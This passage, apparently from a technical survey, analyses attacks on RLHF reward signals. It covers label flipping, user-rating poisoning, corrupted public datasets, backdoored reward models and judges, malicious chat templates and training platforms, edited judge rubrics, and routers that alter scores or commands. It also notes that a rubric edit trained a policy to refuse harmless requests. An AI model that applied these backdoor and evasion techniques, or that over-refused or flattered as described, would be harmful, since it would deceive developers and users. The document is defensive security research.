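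Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out why some flipped labels have more effect than others. They studied a simplified form of DPO in which the policy depends on a fixed set of features. Each label pushes the policy towards the response it favours, and the push is weaker if the policy already favours that response. If the policy gives a response an 88% chance of being the better one, a label in its favour pushes with strength 0.12, and a flipped label pushes the other way with strength 0.88. The flip therefore changes the push by 1. At 50%, the two pushes are 0.5 each, and the change is again 1.

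The size of the change is therefore the same at every point in training. Its direction depends only on how the two responses differ. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose combined push cancels the pull of the honest data at the policy the attacker wants:

sum of the chosen flips' pushes = −(gradient of the honest loss at the target policy)

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Sometimes no such set exists. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to the pull of the honest data. They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Attacks are harder when each comparison has a small effect and the comparisons push in different directions.

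Their tests on real data are small. One used 50 comparisons with 7 flips and another used 401 with 10. In both, the researchers first chose the flips and then defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, so a solution was certain to exist. The methods could find it, but the tests are little evidence of how often an attacker's preferred target is reachable in a dataset of normal size.

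Yang and colleagues also note that a lower β weakens the effect of each flipped label, so more flips may be needed to cancel the same influence. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made their models easier to poison, because it let them move further from where they started. The two results needn't conflict, since changing β in a real training run also changes the influence of the honest data.

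Kusaka and colleagues studied how many label flips could be removed from an existing attack without changing its effect. In the simplest case they analyse, the reward model computes each score from a few thousand fixed features of the response, so a label affects training only through those features. If the dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many different sets of flips have exactly the same effect, and an attacker can use the smallest. In tests on artificial data, the attack could use fewer flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

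This method reduced the number of flips RLHFPoison needed by 8–13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000, but made no difference on a dataset of 3,820. On the largest dataset, the attack with fewer flips also had a weaker effect. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters wrote responses 127% longer than normal instead of 163%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model wrote responses 27% longer instead of 55%. Even with a 30% reduction, an attack that began with 5% of the labels would still need about 3.5%, so the reduction matters less than the choice of target.

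### What an ordinary user can do

Someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answers controls the prompts and the ratings but not the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) compared such a user with an attacker who can write directly into the training data. Most of their experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses. The training set usually had 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned.

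The privileged attacker supplied the question, a false answer and a positive rating. After training, the model gave the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials and 93% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the training method can absorb. The figures do not measure what a member of the public could achieve.

For the ordinary user, the researchers wrote prompts that led the model to produce the false statement in some of its answers, and the user rated those answers up. The results varied widely:

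| What the user tried to plant | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal | 5% | 51–65% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings |
| An insecure way of connecting to a website | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so 51% is about what guessing would give. The feedback did more to remove the model's confidence in the right answer about the imaginary animal than to teach it the false one. When asked an open question, the model answered as it had before the attack. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers, but no developer is likely to train on ratings of which half come from one attacker.

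Insecure code is the exception, and it is more worrying. The model had presumably seen plenty of such code already, so the feedback only had to make an existing behaviour more common. Hillel and colleagues also distinguish between strengthening something a model has already learned and teaching it something new. The flattering GPT-4o update fits this pattern too, since agreeing with users was not a new behaviour for the model.

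The attack was weaker when the researchers switched from KTO to DPO. With 10% of the data again poisoned, they reported that the model gave the false statement about the imaginary animal in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They describe this as comparable to the KTO result, but the multiple-choice figure is far below the 51% reported for KTO. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test did not fall noticeably in any of the experiments, so that kind of test would not reveal the attack.

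A real provider might notice the attack in other ways. Two hundred ratings from one account, all on variations of the same odd request, should be easy to find if the provider looks for them. With some extra effort, an attacker could spread the ratings over many accounts and reword the prompts.

### Share or absolute number

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether the effect of bad labels depends on their absolute number or their share of the training data. If the share matters, collecting more honest data is a defence, but if the absolute number matters, a few hundred bad labels could be enough to corrupt a model however much honest data a developer collects.

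Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their proportion. In their test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the proportion mattered more. Two passes of training on data that was 3% poisoned exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor.

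The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests how both could be right. To cancel a preference that 88% of honest labels support, an attacker has to add about 0.76 false comparisons for every honest one on the same question. Honest comparisons on unrelated questions don't change that number. The ordinary ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment came from a general-purpose dataset and would have contained little or nothing about the planted news, so almost nothing counteracted the false ratings. In Rando and Tramèr's data, every honest comparison taught the reward model to prefer the less harmful response, so the false labels had to teach it an exception for the trigger against tens of thousands of honest ones.

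On this account, the damage depends on the share of bad labels among those that bear on the same behaviour. Doubling a dataset by adding cooking questions would not protect a model against corrupted labels about a small company's products, whereas a few hundred more honest comparisons about those products would help much more. This is an interpretation, and a proper test would vary the number of honest labels on the attacked topic while keeping everything else fixed.

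Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approached the question mathematically. Their attacker adds preference pairs to a clean dataset and wants to impose a complete target policy, meaning the probability of every response to every prompt. For RLHF with single-turn prompts, they prove that this many added pairs are enough, rounded up to a whole number:

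(λ × w² + 2 × n × w) / 0.278

Here n is the number of clean pairs, w is the size of the reward model parameters that produce the target policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. With 40,000 clean pairs and a negligible λ, the formula gives about 29,000 if w is 0.1, and about 290,000, or seven times the clean data, if w is 1.

The formula is an upper bound. It shows that 29,000 poisoned pairs are enough in the first example, but not whether 500 would be. It therefore doesn't establish that the number an attacker needs grows in proportion to the original dataset, which is how Yang and colleagues describe the result. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset. If the rest of the expression comes to 1,000 and there are 40,000 clean pairs, the lower bound is −39,000, which doesn't rule out any number of poisoned pairs.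 They acknowledge that the bound is informative only if the clean dataset is small or the target is far from the starting model.

An attacker who wants to change the whole policy probably still needs to corrupt a large number of labels, because they have to outweigh the honest labels on every subject. Experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues support this. When they tried to make a model generally harmful without a trigger, poisoning the most influential 25% of the data had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. Few outsiders could corrupt a quarter of a large dataset. The attacks that succeeded with less than 1% of the data used a trigger or focused on a single response.

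The theory also predicts that DPO resists corrupted labels better, relative to RLHF, the further the target policy lies from the starting model. The experiments are inconclusive. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to poison than Rando and Tramèr had found RLHF, but Wu, Hong and colleagues got only modest results from poisoning DPO. These studies had different aims and chose their poisoned pairs differently, so developers have little basis for choosing between the two methods on security grounds.

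### Larger models

The language models in these experiments mostly have between 3 and 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Within that range, larger models were not clearly safer. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared at the same 5% poisoning rate in both model sizes they tested, and *PoisonBench* found that larger models were not inherently more resistant. In Kusaka and colleagues' tests of RLHFPoison, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was affected more than the 7-billion-parameter version on one dataset and slightly less on the other. A comparison between two models that differ in size by a factor of two is weak evidence about models many times larger.

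The training process may matter more than size. Large developers can collect labels in repeated rounds, asking people to judge the newest version of the policy. If the policy has started to praise a product too often, honest labellers in the next round may mark it down. They would miss a backdoor, because their prompts would not contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr used a fixed dataset and expect the attack might behave differently when labels are collected during training. Developers also combine human preferences with judge models and automatic checks, so poisoned human labels would influence only part of the score.

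Other features of large-scale training could help an attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning had a stronger effect with more passes over the data or a lower β. Training longer against a reward model, or letting the policy drift further, moves the policy closer to what the reward model scores highly. This would shrink the gap that protected Rando and Tramèr's policies at low levels of poisoning.

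Hillel and colleagues tried one step of their attack on a commercial model. Their prompts led GPT-5 to write the planted statement in 43% of attempts, which shows that a user can get a leading model to produce the output they want to rate up. They had no way to train GPT-5 on ratings of that output, and a commercial provider may filter such ratings.

The best evidence about large models comes from the goblin habit that OpenAI's models picked up in training. It shows that a skewed reward can change a leading model's behaviour, at least when the skew is consistent and the behaviour is easy to learn. But that skew came from a reward OpenAI had designed, not from labellers. Whether a small group of labellers could skew the reward at that scale, when thousands of honest colleagues outnumber them, is still unknown. No developer appears to have published an experiment in which it flipped labels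 in a leading model's preference data and measured the result.

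## Reward models, datasets and training platforms from others

Someone who publishes a reward model, hosts a preference dataset or runs a training platform has far more influence over the scores than any single labeller. Developers who use other people's work also inherit its mistakes, and the known faults in widely used preference data have so far been accidental.

### What comes with a downloaded reward model

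The download contains the model's weights, usually a prompt template and sometimes loading code. The template is a short program that arranges the prompt and response into the text the model reads. The loading code builds and runs the model on the developer's computer. The developer also inherits the effects of the preference data behind the weights, often without ever looking at it. A malicious publisher could tamper with any of these:

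| Part | What the publisher could change | What a file scanner can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The scores, on one topic or when a trigger appears | Programs that run when the file loads | A bias or backdoor in the numbers |
| Prompt template | The text the model reads before scoring | Known malware and unsafe code | Plain text that slants the score |
| Loading code | The calculation of the score, or anything else the computer can do | Known malware and suspicious commands | A small change to the arithmetic |
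| Preference data | The labels | Malware in the files | False labels |

Files in pickle, an older Python format, can run code as soon as someone loads them, and attackers have put such files on public hubs, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026). Scanners are designed to find harmful programs, and developers can avoid running code on loading by using safetensors, a format that holds only data. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that safetensors does nothing about malicious behaviour stored in the weights.

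Ordinary testing would also miss a backdoor unless the tester guessed its trigger. Inspecting the weights may eventually work better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's weights can reveal the trigger.

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, shows a scan result beside each file. On the page of one reward model from Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, the label "Safe" appears beside the weights, settings and read-me file. The label means that the scanners found no harmful code, so it is not evidence that the model scores fairly.

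The code that comes with a model can also hide a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a backdoor in the code that defines a model for images and text. This code runs automatically when a developer loads the model. Hugging Face's software normally asks developers to permit custom code first, but some models don't work without that code. In a reward model, a line of such code could add a point to the score of every response that mentions a certain product. Someone who read the code could find that line more easily than a similar bias in the weights, which would be spread over billions of numbers.

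### Templates that add hidden instructions

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only the chat templates of 18 models from seven families, not their weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the altered template added hidden instructions to the model's input, and accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the models showed no measurable decline.

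The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that may be hundreds of lines long. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and none of its scanners raised a warning. The researchers later removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models on a personal computer. Neither had committed to a fix by publication.

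These tests covered chat models and agents, not graders. The attack would probably also work on a judge model, which is a chat model with instructions for scoring. It is less certain to work on an ordinary reward model, which also receives its input through a template but outputs a number instead of following instructions. The attacker would need to find text that shifts the number, and adding the same text to every response might raise all the scores equally, which would have no effect on training.

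Templates are at least readable, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a downloaded template with the original publisher's version. The tool would catch someone who altered the template and re-uploaded the model, but not a malicious original publisher. It would also flag the many templates that organisations have customised for good reasons.

### A few datasets behind many models

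There are many examples of heavy reuse of public preference datasets, though there appears to be no full count of how many models depend on each one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes the UltraFeedback, Skywork and Tulu 3 datasets as widely adopted. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all scored by GPT-4. A popular version, described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), turns these scores into preference pairs by marking the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model on this version.

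Other datasets include UltraFeedback. One of the five widely used preference datasets examined in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combines more than seven others, including UltraFeedback, into 272,898 pairs. UltraFeedback also supplies 340,025 of the about 796,000 pairs (43%) in another popular mixture, from a project called RLHFlow, according to figures in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025).

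Suppose someone reversed every UltraFeedback label on a topic, and UltraFeedback supplied 43% of the RLHFlow mixture's pairs on that topic. If untampered labels favour the better response 88% of the time, the mixture's labels would do so only 55% of the time. The score gap that a reward model learns would shrink from 2 points to about 0.2. On any topic where UltraFeedback supplied more than half the pairs, the reward model would learn to score the worse response higher.

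Reward models are also concentrated. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced eight reward models trained on one collection of preference pairs, and the largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks in the paper. Because the eight share training data, they would not count as independent sources in a majority vote. Another open reward model, LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, had 62,006 downloads in one month in mid-2026, although a single automated system can account for many downloads.

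Faults can spread through shared data by accident. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, were browsing UltraFeedback's highest-rated responses when they noticed that some overall scores looked badly wrong. They reported a bug to the dataset's makers and told the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr. In a note, the user dvilasuero put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000. The scores were far enough off that the fault was easy to see by reading examples.

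In the other accident, Skywork's first preference dataset included material from an Argilla dataset that overlapped with RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Skywork later removed 4,957 pairs because of the overlap. A reward model trained on the original data could have scored well on the benchmark partly because that data contained similar prompts.

Even an accurate copy of a dataset reflects its makers' choices. UltraFeedback's original labels rate helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the version with one winner per prompt must rank one above the other whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. A developer who disagrees with those choices has a validity problem, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

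### A training platform that flips labels

Developers also rely on other people's training software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies what a malicious platform could do with a customer's preference data. The attacker could build the platform or alter an open-source one. TRL, an open-source library for training models on preference data, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025.

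In one attack, the training platform uses a classifier to find comparisons on a target topic in a customer's data. The platform swaps the winner and loser in some or all of these comparisons, then trains the reward model and policy as usual. Customers whose data doesn't touch the topic get normal results, so most of them would have no reason to suspect the platform.

In the experiment, the customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech, and the platform worked against this. Entezami and Naseh trained a classifier to recognise hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. They took 6,192 comparisons from the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr had also used, choosing them so that 1,548, or a quarter, involved hate speech. They then flipped different shares of that quarter and trained two small reward models, one based on DistilBERT and the other on GPT-2:

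| Share of hate-speech labels flipped | Accuracy of DistilBERT | Accuracy of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

In the last row, the platform has reversed a quarter of all training labels, yet GPT-2's accuracy is only 3.3 percentage points lower, while DistilBERT's is 6.7 points lower. GPT-2's accuracy rose slightly between 25% and 50%, and again between 75% and 100%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were about as large as some of the effects.

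Entezami and Naseh also compared how the reward models scored 1,284 samples related to hate speech. The poisoned models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the poisoned models would encourage such text. This is weak evidence, because a reward model's scores matter only relative to that same model's other scores.

Their test of the trained policies is more informative, because one clean reward model scored all the responses. They trained three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, against the clean and poisoned reward models. Flipping 25% of the hate-speech labels was enough to noticeably change the distribution of scores. Scores generally fell, especially when the platform had flipped every targeted label, but the pattern varied between models. With the largest policy, scores moved closer to zero. Using GPT-2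 instead of DistilBERT as the reward model produced similar shifts.

The clean reward model is an unreliable measure, however, because it agreed with only about two-thirds of the test labels. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that human evaluation would be more reliable and that all their models had fewer than a billion parameters. They chart the policies' scores but do not report how much hate speech the policies produced. The experiment shows that a platform can carry out this attack and affect the policy, but it gives little indication of how severe the effect would be in a large model.

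### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

A customer of this platform would see only one of the accuracy figures in the table and would have no clean version of the model to compare it with. An accuracy of 63.36% looks normal for a small reward model. The GPT-2 model with half the targeted labels flipped was slightly more accurate than the clean DistilBERT model, so a customer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the poisoned one.

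Overall accuracy also dilutes a fault on one topic, just as an average score does. Suppose a reward model is right on a fraction a of test pairs, and an attacker completely reverses its preferences on a topic that makes up a fraction f of the test. Its overall accuracy then falls by

f × (2a − 1)

When a is 66.65% and f is 25%, accuracy falls by 8.3 points. When f is 1%, it falls by only 0.33 points, and the developer would need about 80,000 test pairs for that fall to equal two standard errors. On the affected topic alone, accuracy falls by 33 points, so a developer who knew which topic to test would need only 8 pairs.

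The platform may also calculate the accuracy figure itself. *AlignTune* (2026), for example, describes a toolkit that can label data, train a reward model and measure the model's accuracy. Nothing suggests that AlignTune is malicious, but a dishonest platform with the same functions could flip the test labels along with the training labels, or report a false number. A customer can prevent this by withholding some comparisons from the platform and using them to test the reward model on a separate machine.

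### Backdoored reward models and judges

A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to show a reward model passing a backdoor to a language model during reinforcement learning. They used 50,000 film reviews and poisoned 10% of the reward model's training data, so that a trigger word in the prompt made it reward the wrong judgement of a review. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.72% to 92.47%. They then used it to train GPT-2, which judged 92.64% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 93.76% without the attack, but gave the attacker's answer 98.37% of the time when the trigger was present.

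The experiment is small, and judging whether a review is positive is much easier than writing a good answer. Shi and colleagues also put the trigger into the policy's training prompts, which someone who only publishes a reward model can't do. If the developer's prompts never contain the trigger, the reward model never gives the false scores and the policy can't learn from them. An attacker in that position would do better with a bias on a common topic, or with a trigger that people often type.

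Judge models can have backdoors too. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to score answers from 1 to 5, and a second model that always included a trigger in its answers. They compared attackers with different levels of access, each poisoning 10% of the judge's training data. These are the results with a rare word as the trigger:

| What the attacker controls | Average score before | Average score after | Answers given the top score after |
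|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, as with poisoned web pages | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Text and labels, as with a malicious labeller | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Everything, as with a publisher of weights | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

The answers were poor. GPT-4o mini, used for comparison, scored them about 1.6 on average. When the attacker had full control, poisoning only 1% of the data still raised the judge's average score to about 4.6. The judge agreed with GPT-4o mini on 42.5% of ordinary answers before the main full-control attack and 45% afterwards, so checking agreement would not have revealed the attack. Tong and colleagues also poisoned a safety filter. The share of unsafe prompts containing the trigger that it passed as safe rose from 45% to 83%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%.

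Tong and colleagues tested these judges in evaluation and did not train a policy against them. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to use the trigger only if it happened to write it, and it might never write a particular rare word. But the researchers also used a writing style as a trigger, which earned the top score for 62.5% of answers when the attacker had full control and 85% when the attacker had a labeller's access. A policy could easily produce a style by chance, and training would then reinforce it.

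The most effective defence tested was averaging the judge's weights with those of another judge fine-tuned from the same starting model. This reduced the average score from 4.90 to 1.62 and eliminated the top scores, even though both judges had backdoors. More training on clean data reduced the share of top scores from 94% to 6%. These results come from answers to just 80 prompts, and averaging requires a second judge fine-tuned from the same model.

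A downloaded reward model that scores nonsense highly may contain a planted backdoor, or it may just have an ordinary weakness. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading open reward models can score meaningless text above GPT-5's answers, even though nobody had tampered with the models.

### Edited instructions for a judge

Developers share and revise judges' scoring instructions as well as their weights. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for edits to the instructions that would keep a judge accurate on a benchmark but make it less accurate on other data (the target). The judge was Qwen3-14B, an open model, and its weights did not change. In one test of helpfulness, its agreement with human preferences rose from 72.8% to 73.2% on the benchmark but fell from 61.9% to 52.4% on the target. In the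 worst case, a test of harmlessness, agreement rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark and fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target.

Reading the instructions might not reveal the problem, because people and language models generally preferred the edited versions to the originals in blind comparisons. Innocent edits can also do harm. Rewriting the instructions without any feedback reduced target accuracy in the helpfulness test from 61.9% to 57.2%. A secret edit is a failure of integrity, but it becomes a failure of validity if the developer tests the new instructions on a benchmark and adopts them as the agreed procedure.

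Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the judge's labels. A different model preferred the policies trained under the edited instructions to those trained under the original ones only 40% of the time for helpfulness and 42% for harmlessness. In one example, the edited instructions treated refusing as the safest response, and the policy learned to refuse harmless requests.

Standard precautions helped only a little. A majority vote among three judges reduced the accuracy loss from 9.5 to 5.8 points in the helpfulness test, but only from 27.9 to 25.7 in the worst case. Requiring the instructions to pass a second benchmark made no difference in the worst case.

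### Testing the finished policy

A developer can reasonably expect tests of the trained policy to reveal a bad reward model when the damage is broad or affects something the developer cares about. Entezami and Naseh's customer wanted less hate speech and would presumably measure it before releasing the model. A policy is also harder to corrupt than a reward model, so a weak bias in the reward model may never reach the policy.

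The argument is much weaker for a bias on a topic that nobody tests. Ding and colleagues could see that their policies had become worse by comparing them with policies trained under the original instructions. A developer with only the corrupted policy cannot make that comparison. If the developer evaluates the policy with the same reward model, or with another trained on the same dataset, the test will share the bias.

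*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors survive standard functional tests. They may also survive further training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an agent that acquired a backdoor from fine-tuning data that was 5% poisoned. Further training with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks raised its completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 10 percentage points, but the backdoor worked as well as before. The score depended only on whether the agent completed the task, which it could do while also following the attacker's instructions.

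A developer who notices something wrong with the policy still has to find the cause. OpenAI took several months to trace the goblins to a reward it had designed itself. A developer who downloaded a reward model whose preference data is not public may be unable to find the cause, and may have to retrain the policy with a different reward model.

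## Scoring APIs and the services in between

A developer can also rent a grader instead of downloading one. The training code then sends every response to another company's machines and gets a score back, often through a router. The developer can't inspect the grader's weights, and someone along the route may change the score after the grader computes it.

### The path of a scoring request

Suppose the training code needs a score for a reply about a refund deadline. It puts the customer's question, the reply, the scoring instructions and an API key (a password for the service) into one request. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects the request on its way to the router. The router decrypts it, checks the key, chooses a provider, attaches its own key for that provider and sends the request to the grader host over a separate encrypted connection. The grader host decrypts the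 request, runs the grader and returns a short record containing a score of, say, 0.85. The router decrypts that record, notes the usage for billing, encrypts the record again and passes it on. The training code then extracts the score.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the full request and reply exist as readable text inside the router. Routers work this way by design, so a dishonest operator doesn't have to break any encryption.

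| Place | What someone there can read | What someone there can change | What TLS protects there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training machine | Everything | The request, the score and the training code | Nothing |
| Networks along the way | Addresses, timing and message sizes | Nothing inside a message, but they can delay or block it | The contents |
| Router | The full request and reply | Both | Nothing |
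| Grader host | The full request | The score | Nothing |

TLS also confirms that the training code has reached the router the developer chose, so a stranger can't easily pose as that router. But even the strictest identity checks don't show whether the router passed on the provider's reply unchanged, as Crosley (2026) notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

Routers can also form chains. In Crosley's example, a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The reseller uses a larger aggregator, which goes through the commercial router OpenRouter to reach the company running the model. The developer chooses only the reseller and can't see the rest of the chain. If one router changes a reply, the others can't detect it, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

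### Where the score can go wrong

Encryption in transit prevents none of these failures:

| Failure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An intruder controls the grader host | The intruder can set any score |
| A thief has a credential | An ordinary key lets the thief use the grader at the developer's expense; an administrator's key may let the thief redirect requests |
| The provider changes the grader version | Scores shift, possibly between two responses in the same group |
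| A router rewrites replies | The router's operator can set any score |
| A software package contains malware | The attacker may be able to change scores or training code on the developer's own machine |
| A request fails and the training code fills in a default | The default replaces the real score |

Developers who distrust other people's routers can run their own, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. This removes the outside operator but makes the developer responsible for the router's security. Crosley describes a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let anyone with an account on a LiteLLM router make it send its provider keys to a machine of their choice. LiteLLM has also fixed a flaw that, under certain conditions, could let an outsider reach a router's management functions without logging in. An intruder with that access might be able to redirect scoring requests to a different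 grader.

### When no score arrives

Some requests fail because the grader host is overloaded, the connection drops or the reply contains no number. A programmer may have written the training code to record a 0 and continue, so that one failure doesn't stop a long run. The policy then learns from that 0 as if the grader had given it.

Suppose four replies deserve scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their training weights are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the request to score the best reply times out and the code records a 0, the weights become −1.72, +0.67, +0.67 and +0.37. The update then discourages the best reply and encourages the other three, including the worst.

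Timeouts that happen at random mostly add noise. But a judge model needs more time to read a long reply, so long replies may time out more often, and the policy would then learn to write short ones. If the default score for a failed request is too high, the policy may instead learn to write replies that make the grader fail, for example when a failed request earns 0.5 and most replies to a hard task earn 0.2.

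A default score also lets attackers change scores that encryption would otherwise protect. Xie and colleagues propose a router that handles readable text only inside sealed hardware, where the operator can't read or alter it. The operator can still make a request fail. If the training code records failures as 0, anyone who can block a request can give that reply a score of 0, and could target the longest replies by message size alone. Leaving failed replies out of the group avoids the false zero, but the attacker would still influence which replies the policy learns from.

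It is unclear how often silent defaults affect real training runs. Two faults that LiteLLM reported in 2026 did not involve scores, but they show how quietly a router can go wrong. In January, an error in a data file made LiteLLM use an outdated list of model prices for about 20 minutes, without any warning. In July, two releases moved some instructions to a different part of customers' requests. The replies were still correct, but the change stopped the provider from reusing earlier work, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Customers could see the effect of the July fault in their bills, but a false zero would not show up there because it costs the same as a real one.

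### A test of 428 routers

The best evidence on dishonest routers comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), in which Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought the paid routers on Taobao, on Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and from Shopify-hosted shops, and got the free ones from public communities. The study concerned AI agents, which issue tool calls. These are instructions for the user's computer to run a command, install software or use another program, and a router can rewrite them on their way back from the model.

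Crosley describes the method in the full paper. The researchers opened an account with each router, sent an agent's programming tasks through it and ran every returned command in a sandbox. They watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They also sent planted credentials through the routers and monitored whether anyone used them. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or software package with one that an attacker controlled.

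| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until certain conditions were met | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers that hid their behaviour acted only after it had handled 50 requests. The other acted only on projects written in Rust or Go, and only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never triggered.

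The nine injecting routers are 2.1% of the total. Among paid routers, the rate was one in 28, or 3.6%, but with so few routers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Most of the full sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it included no routers that companies run for their own staff.

An honest operator can also end up passing requests to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Crosley reports that other people added these decoys to working chains, which then carried about 2 billion tokens. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of those sessions the agent ran commands without asking for approval. The people behind the sessions probably didn't know that their requests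 were passing through a researcher's machine.

### Three defences

Liu and colleagues then built their own malicious router and ran it against four agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None of the four checked whether a reply had changed on the way. The researchers tested three defences that a client can use without help from the provider:

| Defence | Altered commands | Swapped software packages | Attacks that wait for a condition | False alarms |
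|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate: blocks downloads and packages that are not on approved lists | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening: flags tool calls that look unusual | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log: keeps a record of requests and replies | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

These results, which Crosley takes from the full paper, come from artificial test data. The gate's perfect score is also misleading, because attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time in a simple follow-up test, for example by hosting their malware on an approved site. Anomaly screening did much worse when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. It caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped packages. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but it can show afterwards which sessions passed through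 a bad router.

None of the three can prove that a reply is the one the model produced. Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their replies, which no major provider did at the time.

### From commands to scores

Liu and colleagues measured tampering with tool calls, not scores, so 2.1% is not an estimate of how many routers alter scores. Their finding about access still applies, because a router that can replace a command can also replace a score of 0.85 with 0.35. It could probably recognise a scoring request too, because the instructions to a judge model include a request for a score. An attacker who waited for 50 requests before tampering could still alter almost all the scores in a training run with 80,000 requests.

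Anyone can make money from a stolen cloud credential or Ethereum wallet, but a false score is useful only to someone who cares what a particular model learns. Most of the operators in this study would not care about that, so they would have little motive to bias scores deliberately. They would have a reason to run a cheaper judge model than the one the customer paid for, which would corrupt the scores as a side effect. I therefore expect careless or greedy substitution to be more common than deliberate bias.

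A changed number is also harder to notice than changed code or text. Malicious code has to do something, such as contact a server or alter a file, and Liu and colleagues caught routers by watching for such actions. Changed text has to fit what surrounds it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines increasingly subtle ways to insert malicious content, and the subtler methods use a language model to refine the insertion. A false score needs no refining because 0.85 and 0.35 are both ordinary scores, and neither has any effect until the training code uses it.

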